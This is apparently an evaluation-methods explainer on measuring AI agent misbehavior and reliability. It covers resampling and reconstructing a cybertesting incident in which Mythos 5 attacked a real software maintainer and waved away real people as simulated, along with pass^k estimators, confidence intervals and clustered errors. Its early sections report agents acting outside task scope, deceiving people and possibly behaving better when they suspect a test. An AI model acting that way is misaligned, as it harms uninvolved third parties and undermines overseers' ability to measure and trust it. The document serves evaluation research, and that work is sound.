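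Anthropic also tested a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It inserted the reminder at different distances before a harmful action by Mythos 5:

| Model turns between reminder and action | Continuations that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The company calls this a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own continued activity override the instruction. But if those turns came from the original transcript, the model wrote them without seeing any reminder. The edited transcript would then show an agent that had ignored the reminder for three turns, which would be rare in a real run because the agent stops at once 90% of the time. The 40% figure would apply to agents that have already carried on despite a reminder, and would not mean that reminders wear off after three turns.

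### What the prefix already contains

The research model had been attacking other systems for more than 400 actions by the time it stopped, and every resample included that history. Anthropic acknowledges that its resamples may misbehave partly because the model is continuing the behavior already in the transcript.

The company's tests of newer models show how much a result can depend on the prefix. It gave each model transcripts cut just before a harmful step and counted how often the model declined to proceed on the next turn. Claude Opus 5 declined every time in the Mythos 5 transcript, almost never in the research model's transcript and about half the time in the Opus 4.7 transcript. Claude Mythos 5.1 was more consistent, declining about 85%, 75% and 82% of the time, respectively. Someone who resampled Opus 5 from only one of these transcripts could have concluded that it always declines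 or that it almost never does. Anthropic warns that the models were continuing another model's actions, and only for a single turn.

More samples from the same point don't solve this problem. Separate continuations of a fixed prefix are independent draws, so a thousand of them give a precise rate for that prefix but very little information about other prefixes. Anthropic had this problem when it compared Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions after dangerous and harmless actions. It noted that extra answers at the same actions would hardly improve the comparison because such answers are highly correlated, so it needed more actions to ask about.

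The UK AISI incident allows a direct comparison between resampling and runs from the start. AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times across several models, with real internet access. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). In the most serious run, it tried to attack an open-source software maintainer who had nothing to do with the exercise.

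Järviniemi and colleagues resumed that run from the compaction summary written shortly before a key step in the attack. They first replaced wording that described real people as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. They tested nine different numbers of clarifications, running 25 continuations with simulated tools for each. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every continuation even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section saying that the maintainer was real and must not be attacked, it still attacked in 3 of 25 continuations.

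This prefix therefore led to the same outcome every time, even though at most 21% of the scenario's runs went wrong. The 21% covers any unsanctioned action, so the rate for this particular attack must be lower. By the time of the summary, the agent had already set up an account and made its first move against the maintainer. Even when models did not continue the attack, they typically did not undo those earlier actions.

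You can separate a model's tendency from its inherited history by resampling from a series of earlier points and finding where the rate of misbehavior rises. Anthropic did a little of this with Mythos 5. At a point where the model was only exploring what it could reach and had done nothing harmful, 74% to 89% of continuations acted outside the sandbox. The tendency to leave the sandbox was therefore present before any harm, although the model was already on the internet by then and may have been heading toward this behavior for some time.

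### Twenty more chances to stop

The 5.5% stopping rate covers ten actions, but the attack could have gone on for hundreds. Suppose the research model had continued for 20 windows of ten actions each. If it has a 5.5% chance of stopping in every window, whatever it did before, the chance that it is still going at the end is

0.945^20 = 32%.

On average, such an agent would stop after about 18 windows, so the original run would have been unlikely to stop at that exact point but quite likely to stop eventually. Investigators also chose the point because the model had stopped there, and an agent with many small chances to stop will usually do so at a point where stopping was improbable.

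At the other extreme, something settled early in each continuation determines whether the model stops. For example, the model might write in its first few sentences that the company is part of the exercise, and that statement stays in its context and shapes every later decision. If 5.5% of continuations start in a way that leads the model to stop within ten actions and the rest never stop, then 94.5% are still going after 20 windows.

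Many cases lie in between. Suppose half of the continuations can never stop and the other half have an 11% chance in each window. The rate in the first window is again 5.5%, and about 55% of continuations last through all 20. With 1,000 continuations, the expected numbers are:

| | Independent chances | Half can stop | Persistent disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in window 1 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
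| Stop in window 2 | 52 | 49 | 0 |
| Stop in window 20 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Still going after window 20 | 323 | 549 | 945 |

Ten-action continuations can't distinguish these cases, however many there are. A second window would rule out the fully persistent case, but separating the other two takes much longer continuations, with simulated tools that stay believable throughout.

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the model's decisions to stop are independent or correlated, but other results suggest some correlation. The prefill about a simulation cut the stopping rate to zero, so a model that writes such a sentence itself probably becomes less likely to stop later. Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn of 25 continuations. The longer the attack went on, the more often the model said that the maintainer was simulated. A second model reviewed the tool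 results and judged that in 18 of the 25 they suggested the maintainer was real. If the research model behaves similarly, 32% is too optimistic. But new evidence, such as another real company's name, could raise the chance of stopping later, and neither calculation accounts for that.

### Rebuilding the scenario

A reconstruction starts the task from the beginning, so the agent does not inherit an attack already in progress. Anthropic built hacking exercises on a simulated internet, where the only solution lay outside the stated scope. It counted a run as severely harmful if the agent faked an identity, planted malicious software, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

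Järviniemi and colleagues built their own set of 100 scenarios, also simulated, and ran most models through each of them three to five times. They counted runs in which the agent attempted to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. For the four models that both teams tested, the results were:

| | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) |
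|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Both teams found Mythos 5 to be by far the worst, and that ranking is much more reliable than any of the percentages. Their figures for Mythos 5.1 differ by a factor of about 100, partly because Anthropic counts a wider range of actions and uses different scenarios. In both tests an auditor model plays the outside world, but Anthropic's actively tries to draw out bad behavior, so the company expects its rates to be higher than a fixed environment would produce. Neither team's figure is the rate of the original incident, and Anthropic doesn't know how often real work combines an impossible task with unclear permission.

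In the AISI scenarios, the agent begins with a summary of earlier failed attempts at the exercise, because such summaries are normal in long tasks and had played a part in the real incident. Changing the starting point still seems to matter. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 often continued the attack when they started from the incident's own summary, although the criterion there was looser and also counted preparing an attack.

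Another problem is that the model may correctly recognize the simulation. In every severely harmful run that Anthropic reviewed, the model had said that something about the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. The belief that something was fake was false in the original incident, where the evidence was against it. In the reconstruction it was true, and the model may have had good grounds for it, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written them. An 82% rate is less alarming if the agents have correctly detected a simulation than if they have wrongly convinced themselves they are in one, and the test can't fully distinguish these cases.

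OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of the AISI runs, but it stated in 89% of them that its tool results were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident. They still count its attacks as violations because the targets were outside the scope of the task even in a simulated world.

A reconstruction can also fail to reproduce the incident in any run. Anthropic built a simplified version of the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the Claude models in regular use ever carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. The scenario was therefore not too difficult or too artificial to produce the attack. The Claude results don't measure how often OpenAI's own agents would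 repeat it.

Low rates in newer models are hard to interpret because a model may behave better than it otherwise would if it suspects a test of its alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developers and users intend. This is the opposite of the problem with GPT-6 Astra's high rate. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of the AISI runs, and the later Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the drop from 60% to 1% or less came from better training or from the models working out the exercise's purpose.

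## Success on every attempt: pass^k and related measures

A per-run rate describes one run, but people who deploy an agent depend on many. Two measures extend the rate to several attempts at the same task. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

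pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

A benchmark calculates these for each task and averages them over all its tasks.

Pass@k suits work such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out an attempt that worked. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where a good answer to one customer doesn't make up for a bad answer to the next.

### Estimating both measures from n runs

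Because p is unknown, a tester runs the task n times and counts c successes. Estimating pass^k as (c/n)^k, the formula in *Pass@k vs Pass^k* (Schmid, 2025), gives a result that is too high on average. For a task with p = 50%, the true pass^2 is 25%. Two runs will produce zero, one or two successes with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and the formula will give 0%, 25% or 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, these estimates average 37.5%.

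A better method looks at every possible group of k runs among the n. There are C(n, k) such groups, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If c runs succeeded, C(c, k) of the groups contain only successes, so the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

Any given group has a probability of p^k of containing only successes, so the expected share of such groups is exactly p^k. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. For pass@k, the tester counts the C(n − c, k) groups that contain only failures. Every other group has at least one success, which gives

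pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) uses this second formula and warns that the shortcut 1 − (1 − c/n)^k consistently gives results that are too low. Both unbiased formulas need at least k runs of each task.

Suppose an agent makes five attempts, A to E, and only A, B and C succeed. Of the ten possible pairs, three (AB, AC and BC) contain only successes, so pass^2 is 30%. Only DE contains no success, so pass@2 is 90%. The shortcuts, (3/5)² and 1 − (2/5)², would give 36% and 84%.

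The bias can be large. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, so its unbiased pass^20 is 8.7%. The paper reports 11.75% because it uses the shortcut. A task with 19 successes out of 20 should add nothing to pass^20, but the shortcut counts it as 0.95^20, or 36% of a task.

### The same average with different pass^k

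The average success rate does not determine pass^k, because it hides how the successes are spread over the tasks. Each of these three agents succeeds in 60% of its runs:

| Success rates | pass^2 | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 36% | 1.7% | 99.9% |
| 90% on half the tasks, 30% on the other half | 45% | 21.5% | 97.1% |
| 100% on 60% of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

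If a is the average success rate, pass^k always lies between a^k and a. It equals a^k when all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and a when every task either always or never succeeds. For k = 2 the gap has an exact meaning: pass^2 − a² is the variance of the success rates between tasks. For the second agent this is 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09, a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and its two success rates do lie 30 points on either side of 60%. (The same variance is behind the intraclass correlation, which the next section uses.)

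Pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, which is easy to confuse with the chance that k different requests all succeed. The third agent's pass^8 of 60% means that if you pick one task at random and repeat it eight times, there is a 60% chance of eight successes. If each of the eight requests is instead a task drawn at random, all three agents have a 60% chance of success on each request and only a 1.7% chance of succeeding on all eight.

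### What τ-bench found in 2024

In τ-bench, a language model plays a customer who follows a hidden instruction, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging a pet bed. The agent talks to the customer, reads a policy document and uses tools to change a database. Software then checks whether the database matches the one outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and whether the agent gave the customer any required information. Yao and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the agent and 1 for the customer, so much of the variation between runs probably came from differences in what the customer said.

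GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of its runs on the 115 retail tasks, but its pass^8 was under 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.612^8, or about 2%, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty. GPT-4o also succeeded only some of the time on many tasks, since an agent that always solved the same 61% of tasks would have a pass^8 of 61%. The second agent in the table above had results close to GPT-4o's.

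Some of this unreliability may have come from the benchmark rather than the agent. According to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*, a review of 100 later airline conversations found that the simulated customer made a mistake critical to the task in 13% of them. If every such mistake made the run fail and the mistakes occurred at random, even a perfect agent would have a pass^8 of only 33% (0.87^8). Some tasks also had wrong answer keys. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

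### Successors and current scores

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added technical support for phones, where the customer also has tools and the agent has to explain what to do with them. τ³-bench followed in March 2026 with corrected tasks and a new banking test with roughly 700 documents. According to systems-analysis.ru, the corrections alone raised airline scores by about 14 to 20 points for the models its maintainers retested, so scores from different versions are not comparable. In *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the best model succeeded in about 25.5% of banking runs. By May the best result was 37.4%, according to Barres, one of the benchmark's maintainers.

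The phone test is nearly solved, with LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* listing a score of 99.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. An average this high limits how unreliable an agent can be over a few attempts, because pass^8 can't be lower than 0.993^8, or 94.5%. But pass^100 could be anywhere from about 50% to 99.3%.

*J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, argues that the original still contains invalid tasks and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) is a harder benchmark in which the AI has to build the customer-service agent. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9% of the simulated conversations, compared with 82.2% for a reference agent built by experts.

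Most of these scores are single-run averages. For repeated runs of recent models, the 507 business tasks are more informative:

| Model | pass@20 | pass^20 (by the shortcut, so somewhat too high) |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 of the models tested, but Claude Opus 5 led on pass^20 with 47.5%. GPT-5.2 never succeeded on 77 tasks, always succeeded on 44, and succeeded intermittently on the other 386, which were 76% of the total.

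GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success but second on pass^20. Its average was 58%, compared with 46% for GPT-5.2, but its pass^20 of 46.9% was about four times GPT-5.2's. Most of its successes must have come from tasks it solved nearly every time. Rankings can also change with far fewer repetitions. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, GPT-5.2 has a higher average than Claude Opus 4.6 (68% against 67%) but a lower pass^3 (53% against 58%).

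### No violation in k runs

Pass^k can be applied to misbehavior by counting a run as a success if it contains no violation. Pass^k is then the chance that k runs of a scenario are all clean. If a grader finds violations in 2 of 50 runs, the estimate of pass^10 is C(48, 10) / C(50, 10), or 64%. If the grader finds none, the estimate is 100% for every k up to 50. That is too reassuring, because an agent with a 2% violation rate has a 36% chance of completing 50 runs without a violation.

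An ordinary benchmark score can't replace this measure. Yao and colleagues point out that τ-bench can pass a run in which the agent breaks policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. An agent that did this every time could have a pass^8 of 100%. An agent that honestly says it couldn't complete a task fails, even though it violates nothing.

An attacker who may retry needs only one violation. The relevant measure is then pass@k, with a violation counted as the success. For a fixed scenario and independent runs, this is simply 100% minus the chance that all k runs are clean. The difference is that an attacker can choose the scenario. Consider again an agent whose average rate of 0.8% comes entirely from a 20% rate in one of 25 scenarios. With ten runs, the results are:

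| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Will ten runs of one randomly chosen scenario all be clean? | (24 + 0.8^10) / 25 | 96.4% |
| Will ten separate requests, each from a random scenario, all be clean? | (1 − 0.008)^10 | 92.3% |
| Will an attacker who knows the weak scenario get a violation? | 1 − 0.8^10 | 89.3% |

The first figure is pass^10 as a benchmark would report it. A company whose agent handles varied requests needs the second, and a company worried about attacks needs the third. The 89.3% figure may underestimate a real attacker's chance of success, because a real attacker can learn from each failed attempt and change the next one. A benchmark that averages pass@k over its scenarios would give only 3.6%, because 24 of the 25 scenarios are useless to the attacker.

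### Princeton's reliability metrics

Pass^k reduces each run to success or failure. Rabanser and colleagues, a team at Princeton University, propose twelve metrics that describe more of an agent's behavior, in four groups:

| Group | What it measures | How |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Agreement between outcomes, similarity of action types and of their order, variation in resource use |
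| Robustness | How well the agent copes with tool faults, changed data formats and paraphrased instructions | Accuracy under each change divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence is a good guide to its success | Agreement between stated confidence and success rates, and how well confidence separates successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule and how serious this is | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

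One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2c/n − 1)² across tasks, where c is the number of successes in n runs. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five have the same outcome, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if only three do. The measure slightly overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score zero, but with five runs it will average 0.2, because chance alone often produces four or five matching outcomes.

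The team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 airline tasks without known errors and on 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires browsing the web and working with files. Accuracy rose steadily with newer models, but overall reliability, which combines the first three groups, improved only slightly. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to solve a task.

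Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time might report 80% confidence on average and still be just as confident in its failures as in its successes. Those confidence scores would not help someone decide which runs to check by hand.

Recent models violated rules less often, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds. A language model judged the violations, so these results depend on its accuracy. The team used temperature zero wherever the model supported it, and warns that this may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

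The models in this study are no longer the newest. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than GPT-5.2 on pass^20, which suggests that reliability has since begun to improve quickly on at least some kinds of task, but this is a single comparison on a different benchmark.

### Rewordings and faults

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) extends pass^k to imperfect conditions. Its *reliability surface* R(k, ε, λ) is the average probability that all k runs succeed when the instructions vary with intensity ε and the tools fail with intensity λ. When ε and λ are both zero, R is ordinary pass^k. The variations include synonyms, irrelevant details and mid-task corrections, and the tool failures include timeouts, incomplete responses and rate-limit errors.

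Rewording the instructions had a clear effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which succeeded in 155 of 160 runs with the original instructions and 141 of 160 with the more heavily reworded ones. The evidence that some faults do more damage than others is much weaker. Gupta concludes that limits on the number of requests do the most damage, because the success rate was 93.75% (75 of 80 runs) with those faults alone and 96.25% (77 of 80) with a mixture of faults.

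The experiments used only 20 tasks, two models from 2024 and k = 2, so they are weak evidence about current agents. But a tester could use the same grid to study misbehavior by counting clean runs at each combination of rewording and faults, and might find that an agent starts to cheat only when its tools fail.

### Objections to pass^k

Estimates of pass^k are very noisy when k is close to n. A task with p = 90% has a true pass^8 of 43%. With eight runs, the estimate is 100% if all of them succeed and 0% otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 50 points. With 40 runs, the standard deviation falls to 19 points. Averaging over 100 such tasks reduces these figures to 5 and 2 points. A tester who can run each task only eight times should therefore use many tasks or report a smaller k.

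Pass^k also mixes inability with inconsistency. When k = n = 8, a task that an agent never solves lowers pass^k as much as a task it solves in seven of eight runs. Reporting pass@k as well separates the two. When k = n, the unbiased pass@k minus the unbiased pass^k is the share of tasks that the agent solves in some runs but not others. GPT-5.2's 76% is this difference.

Measuring consistency separately has the opposite problem, because an agent can score well by failing every time. Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the second-highest outcome consistency, 0.69, to an agent with only 32% accuracy, while an agent with 78.5% accuracy scores 0.50. These scores appear to use an older formula that gave a task zero unless all five runs agreed, so 0.69 would mean full agreement on 18 of the 26 tasks. Under either formula, an agent that cheats in every run is perfectly consistent.

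A more basic objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues agree that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent, but reply that current agents are far from that accuracy. Below 100%, two agents with equal accuracy can need very different precautions. If one always fails on the same tasks, its operator can send those tasks to a person.

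Dependence between runs is a problem mainly when testers apply the result to other conditions. Suppose a server fault makes an agent fail every run on half of all days, and the agent succeeds on every run on the other days. A tester who does all eight runs of a task on one day will find a pass^8 of either 100% or 0%. The average over many days is 50%, which is correct for eight runs on a single day. But for eight runs on eight different days, the chance that all succeed is 0.5^8, or 0.4%. Testers can reduce this problem by spreading the runs of each task over the days and servers that real users will encounter.

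Pass^k also doesn't distinguish minor failures from disasters. Rabanser and colleagues include severity in their safety score and keep that score out of overall reliability, so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare catastrophe. But the safety score is still an average, in which a low-severity violation has a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one has a weight of 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does one that commits a high-severity violation in 1%. Testers can separate the two by calculating a pass^k that counts a run as a success if it contains no high-severity violation. Over 100 separate tasks, the first agent would have no such violations, while the second would probably have at least one.

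## More runs or more scenarios: the uncertainty of a measured rate

If an agent cheats in 1 of 50 runs, its measured rate is 2%, but its true rate could easily be 1% or 6%. That uncertainty comes from chance in the individual runs. An average over a set of scenarios has a second source of uncertainty, because a different set would have given a different average. More runs of the same scenarios reduce only the first kind, so a tester with a limited budget has to choose between more runs per scenario and more scenarios.

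### What a 95% interval means

A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value a stated share of the time. If many testers measured the same agent in the same way and each calculated a 95% interval, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true rate. The 95% is how often the method succeeds, not the probability that the true rate lies in one particular interval.

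The usual method is the normal approximation. If x of n independent runs contain misbehavior, the measured rate is r = x/n and the interval is

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n).

The square root is the *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula when n is large, because the average of many independent results then roughly follows a normal distribution, which has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard errors of its mean.

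The formula works badly for rare failures. With 1 failure in 50 runs, it gives an interval of −1.9% to 5.9%, although a rate can't be negative. It also uses the measured rate to calculate the standard error, so a tester who happens to see few failures gets an interval that is too narrow. With no failures, the interval is 0% to 0%.

Three other methods avoid this. The *Wilson interval* takes each possible true rate p and calculates the standard error from p itself. It includes every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the measured rate. With z = 1.96, the result is

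(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The *exact* or *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses binomial probabilities directly. Its upper end is the rate at which getting x or fewer failures has a 2.5% probability, and its lower end is the rate at which getting x or more failures has a 2.5% probability.

A Bayesian tester starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x + 1. The middle 95% of this distribution is a *credible interval*, which has a 95% probability of containing the rate, given the prior.

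| Method | Interval after 1 failure in 50 runs | How often the interval contains a true rate of 2% (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −1.9% to 5.9% | 64% |
| Wilson | 0.4% to 10.5% | 92% |
| Exact | 0.05% to 10.6% | 98% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.5% to 10.4% | 92% |

No method has exactly 95% coverage at every true rate, because the number of failures is always a whole number. The exact interval's coverage never falls below 95%, so the interval is usually wider than necessary.

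In *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals with fewer than a few hundred datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against the normal approximation. They show that the usual intervals are often much too narrow when a test is small, as many newer ones are. They recommend Bayesian and other alternatives that are just as easy to compute.

For rare misbehavior, even a few hundred runs can be too few. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of no failures in 1,000 runs. The normal approximation is as unreliable there as it was with 50 runs and a 2% rate, because its reliability depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs.

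The Bayesian method has its own weakness when failures are few, because the prior then has a lot of influence. A uniform prior treats a 90% cheating rate as being as plausible as a 1% rate. After 1 failure in 50 runs, it gives a posterior mean of 2/52, or 3.8%, almost twice the measured rate of 2%. A tester could base the prior on earlier models instead, but testers with different priors would then get different intervals from the same runs.

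### Variation between scenarios and between runs

All of these methods assume that the runs are independent and have the same probability of failure. This is reasonable for repeated runs of one scenario but wrong for repeated runs of many scenarios, because five runs of an easy scenario will tend to have the same outcome.

Suppose a tester picks N scenarios at random from a wider population and runs each one m times. Scenario i has a true misbehavior rate p_i. These rates have mean μ and variance σ_b², the variance *between* scenarios. A single run of scenario i, scored 1 for misbehavior and 0 otherwise, has variance p_i(1 − p_i). The average of this variance over all scenarios is σ_w², the variance *within* scenarios.

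The measured rate in a scenario varies because p_i varies, which contributes σ_b², and because of chance in the m runs, which contributes σ_w²/m. Averaging over N scenarios divides both by N:

variance of the average = (σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / N.

More repeats shrink only the second term, while more scenarios shrink both.

The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

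ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

ρ is 0 for an agent that cheats in 8% of the runs of every scenario, and 1 for an agent that cheats in every run of two scenarios out of 25 and never in the others. In the previous section, the agent with success rates of 90% on half its tasks and 30% on the rest had a variance of 0.09 between tasks. Its total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its ρ is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375.

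The total variance σ_b² + σ_w² always equals μ(1 − μ). Replacing σ_b² with ρμ(1 − μ) and σ_w² with (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ) turns the formula into

variance of the average = μ(1 − μ)/(Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first part is the variance the measured rate would have if all Nm runs were independent. The part in square brackets, called the *design effect*, is the factor by which repeating scenarios increases that variance. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent runs that would be equally informative.

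With 25 scenarios, five runs each and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The 125 runs are therefore worth about 42 independent ones. As m grows, this number approaches N/ρ, which is 50 here, so even endless repeats of these scenarios can't do better than 50 independent runs. The benefit of repeats depends strongly on ρ:

| Runs of each of 25 scenarios | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
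| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 89 | 42 | 27 |
| 20 | 172 | 48 | 28 |
| No limit | 250 | 50 | 28 |

Running 125 different scenarios once each would be worth 125 independent runs whatever the value of ρ.

A low ρ can be misleading when misbehavior is rare and concentrated in a few scenarios. Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario out of 25 and never in the rest. Its ρ is only 0.19, because most of the variance comes from chance within the bad scenario. If 4% of scenarios in the wider population are also bad, a random set of 25 has a 36% chance (0.96^25) of containing none, and a tester using that set would see no cheating however often they repeated the runs.

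Testers can calculate a sensible interval without knowing ρ. If every scenario has the same number of runs, they can compute a rate for each scenario, take the standard deviation s of those rates and use s/√N as the standard error. This is a simple case of a *clustered standard error*, which allows for correlation within groups of results, here the repeated runs of each scenario. Evan Miller brought the method to language model testing in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller focused mainly on benchmarks with several questions about the same passage of text, and found that clustered standard errors could be more than three times as large as the usual ones.

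### How much repeats helped on coding problems

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of variance on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They gave the problems to 16 models with two prompts and ran each combination five times, for 15,840 runs in total. LeetCode's software judged the answers.

The models were very consistent. On average, 80% of the problems had the same result in all five runs. Without two models that had run under different settings, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744.

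Running each problem infinitely many times instead of once can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/ρ. The median of this limit was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. For the model that varied most between runs, the interval would narrow by 23%.

Treating all 495 runs of a model as independent made the interval for its success rate on new problems of the same kind about half as wide as it should have been. It also made the interval for the model's success rate on these exact 99 problems about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted differences in difficulty between the problems as chance variation. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable, and so were the top three models.

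These figures are for single answers to coding problems at a temperature of 0.3, and agents probably vary more between runs. In *AgentLens*, half of the 32 test points had mixed results over five runs, compared with a fifth of the problems here. If so, repeats would be more useful for agents than this study suggests. Zhou and colleagues also expect a higher limit at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty.

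### When repeats are worth buying

Repeats are the right choice when a tester wants to know about particular scenarios. An investigator who has reconstructed an incident wants the rate in that scenario, and running others won't help. Repeats also suit a company that checks every new version of its agent on the same 25 scenarios. In both cases the variance between scenarios doesn't matter, and the variance of the average is σ_w²/(Nm), which keeps falling as m grows.

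The answers to the two questions can have very different margins of error. Suppose an agent is run five times in each of 25 scenarios and cheats in 8% of the 125 runs, and ρ is 0.5. The standard error of the cheating rate is 1.7 percentage points for these 25 scenarios and 4.2 points for the population they came from. Treating the runs as independent gives 2.4 points, which is wrong for both.

Repeats are also nearly as good as new scenarios if ρ is small. At ρ = 0.02, running each of 25 scenarios five times gives as precise an estimate as 116 independent runs, and running each 20 times gives as precise an estimate as 362.

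Cost can justify repeats as well, because a new scenario is usually much more expensive than another run. If a scenario costs C to build and each run costs c, a set of N scenarios costs N(C + mc). Minimizing the variance for a fixed budget gives the best number of runs per scenario:

m = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × C/c).

This is the formula Zhou and colleagues use, written in terms of ρ. On their coding problems, repeats become worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs per problem are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. Scenarios for agents can cost far more. If building a realistic company network takes $2,000 of an engineer's time, each run costs $5, and ρ is 0.5, the best choice is 20 runs per scenario.

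The assumption that each problem costs as much as 88 runs doesn't need to be exact. If a problem cost ten times that much, using five runs per problem would make the interval only 1.3% wider than using the optimal number. If it cost a tenth as much, the interval would be 9% wider.

A tester also needs at least two runs per scenario to estimate ρ. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem before deciding how to use the rest of the budget.

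### Comparing two agents

Treating repeats as independent causes even more trouble when testers compare agents. They often report a p-value, the probability of finding a difference at least as large as theirs if the agents were equally prone to cheat. A small p-value is evidence that the difference isn't due to chance.

Suppose two agents, A and B, always behave the same way when a scenario is repeated. Across 25 scenarios they differ in five. In four of these only A cheats, and in the fifth only B does. If each agent were equally likely to be the one that cheats when they differ, the chance of A being the cheater in at least four of the five would be 6/32, or 19%, so this result is weak evidence that A is worse.

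Now suppose the tester repeats everything and counts each pair of runs as a separate comparison:

| Runs per scenario | Only A cheats | Only B cheats | p-value if runs are treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 | less than 0.000000001 |

The repeats added no information about other scenarios, so the p-value should have stayed at 0.19. A tester could make almost any difference between two agents look certain by repeating runs often enough.

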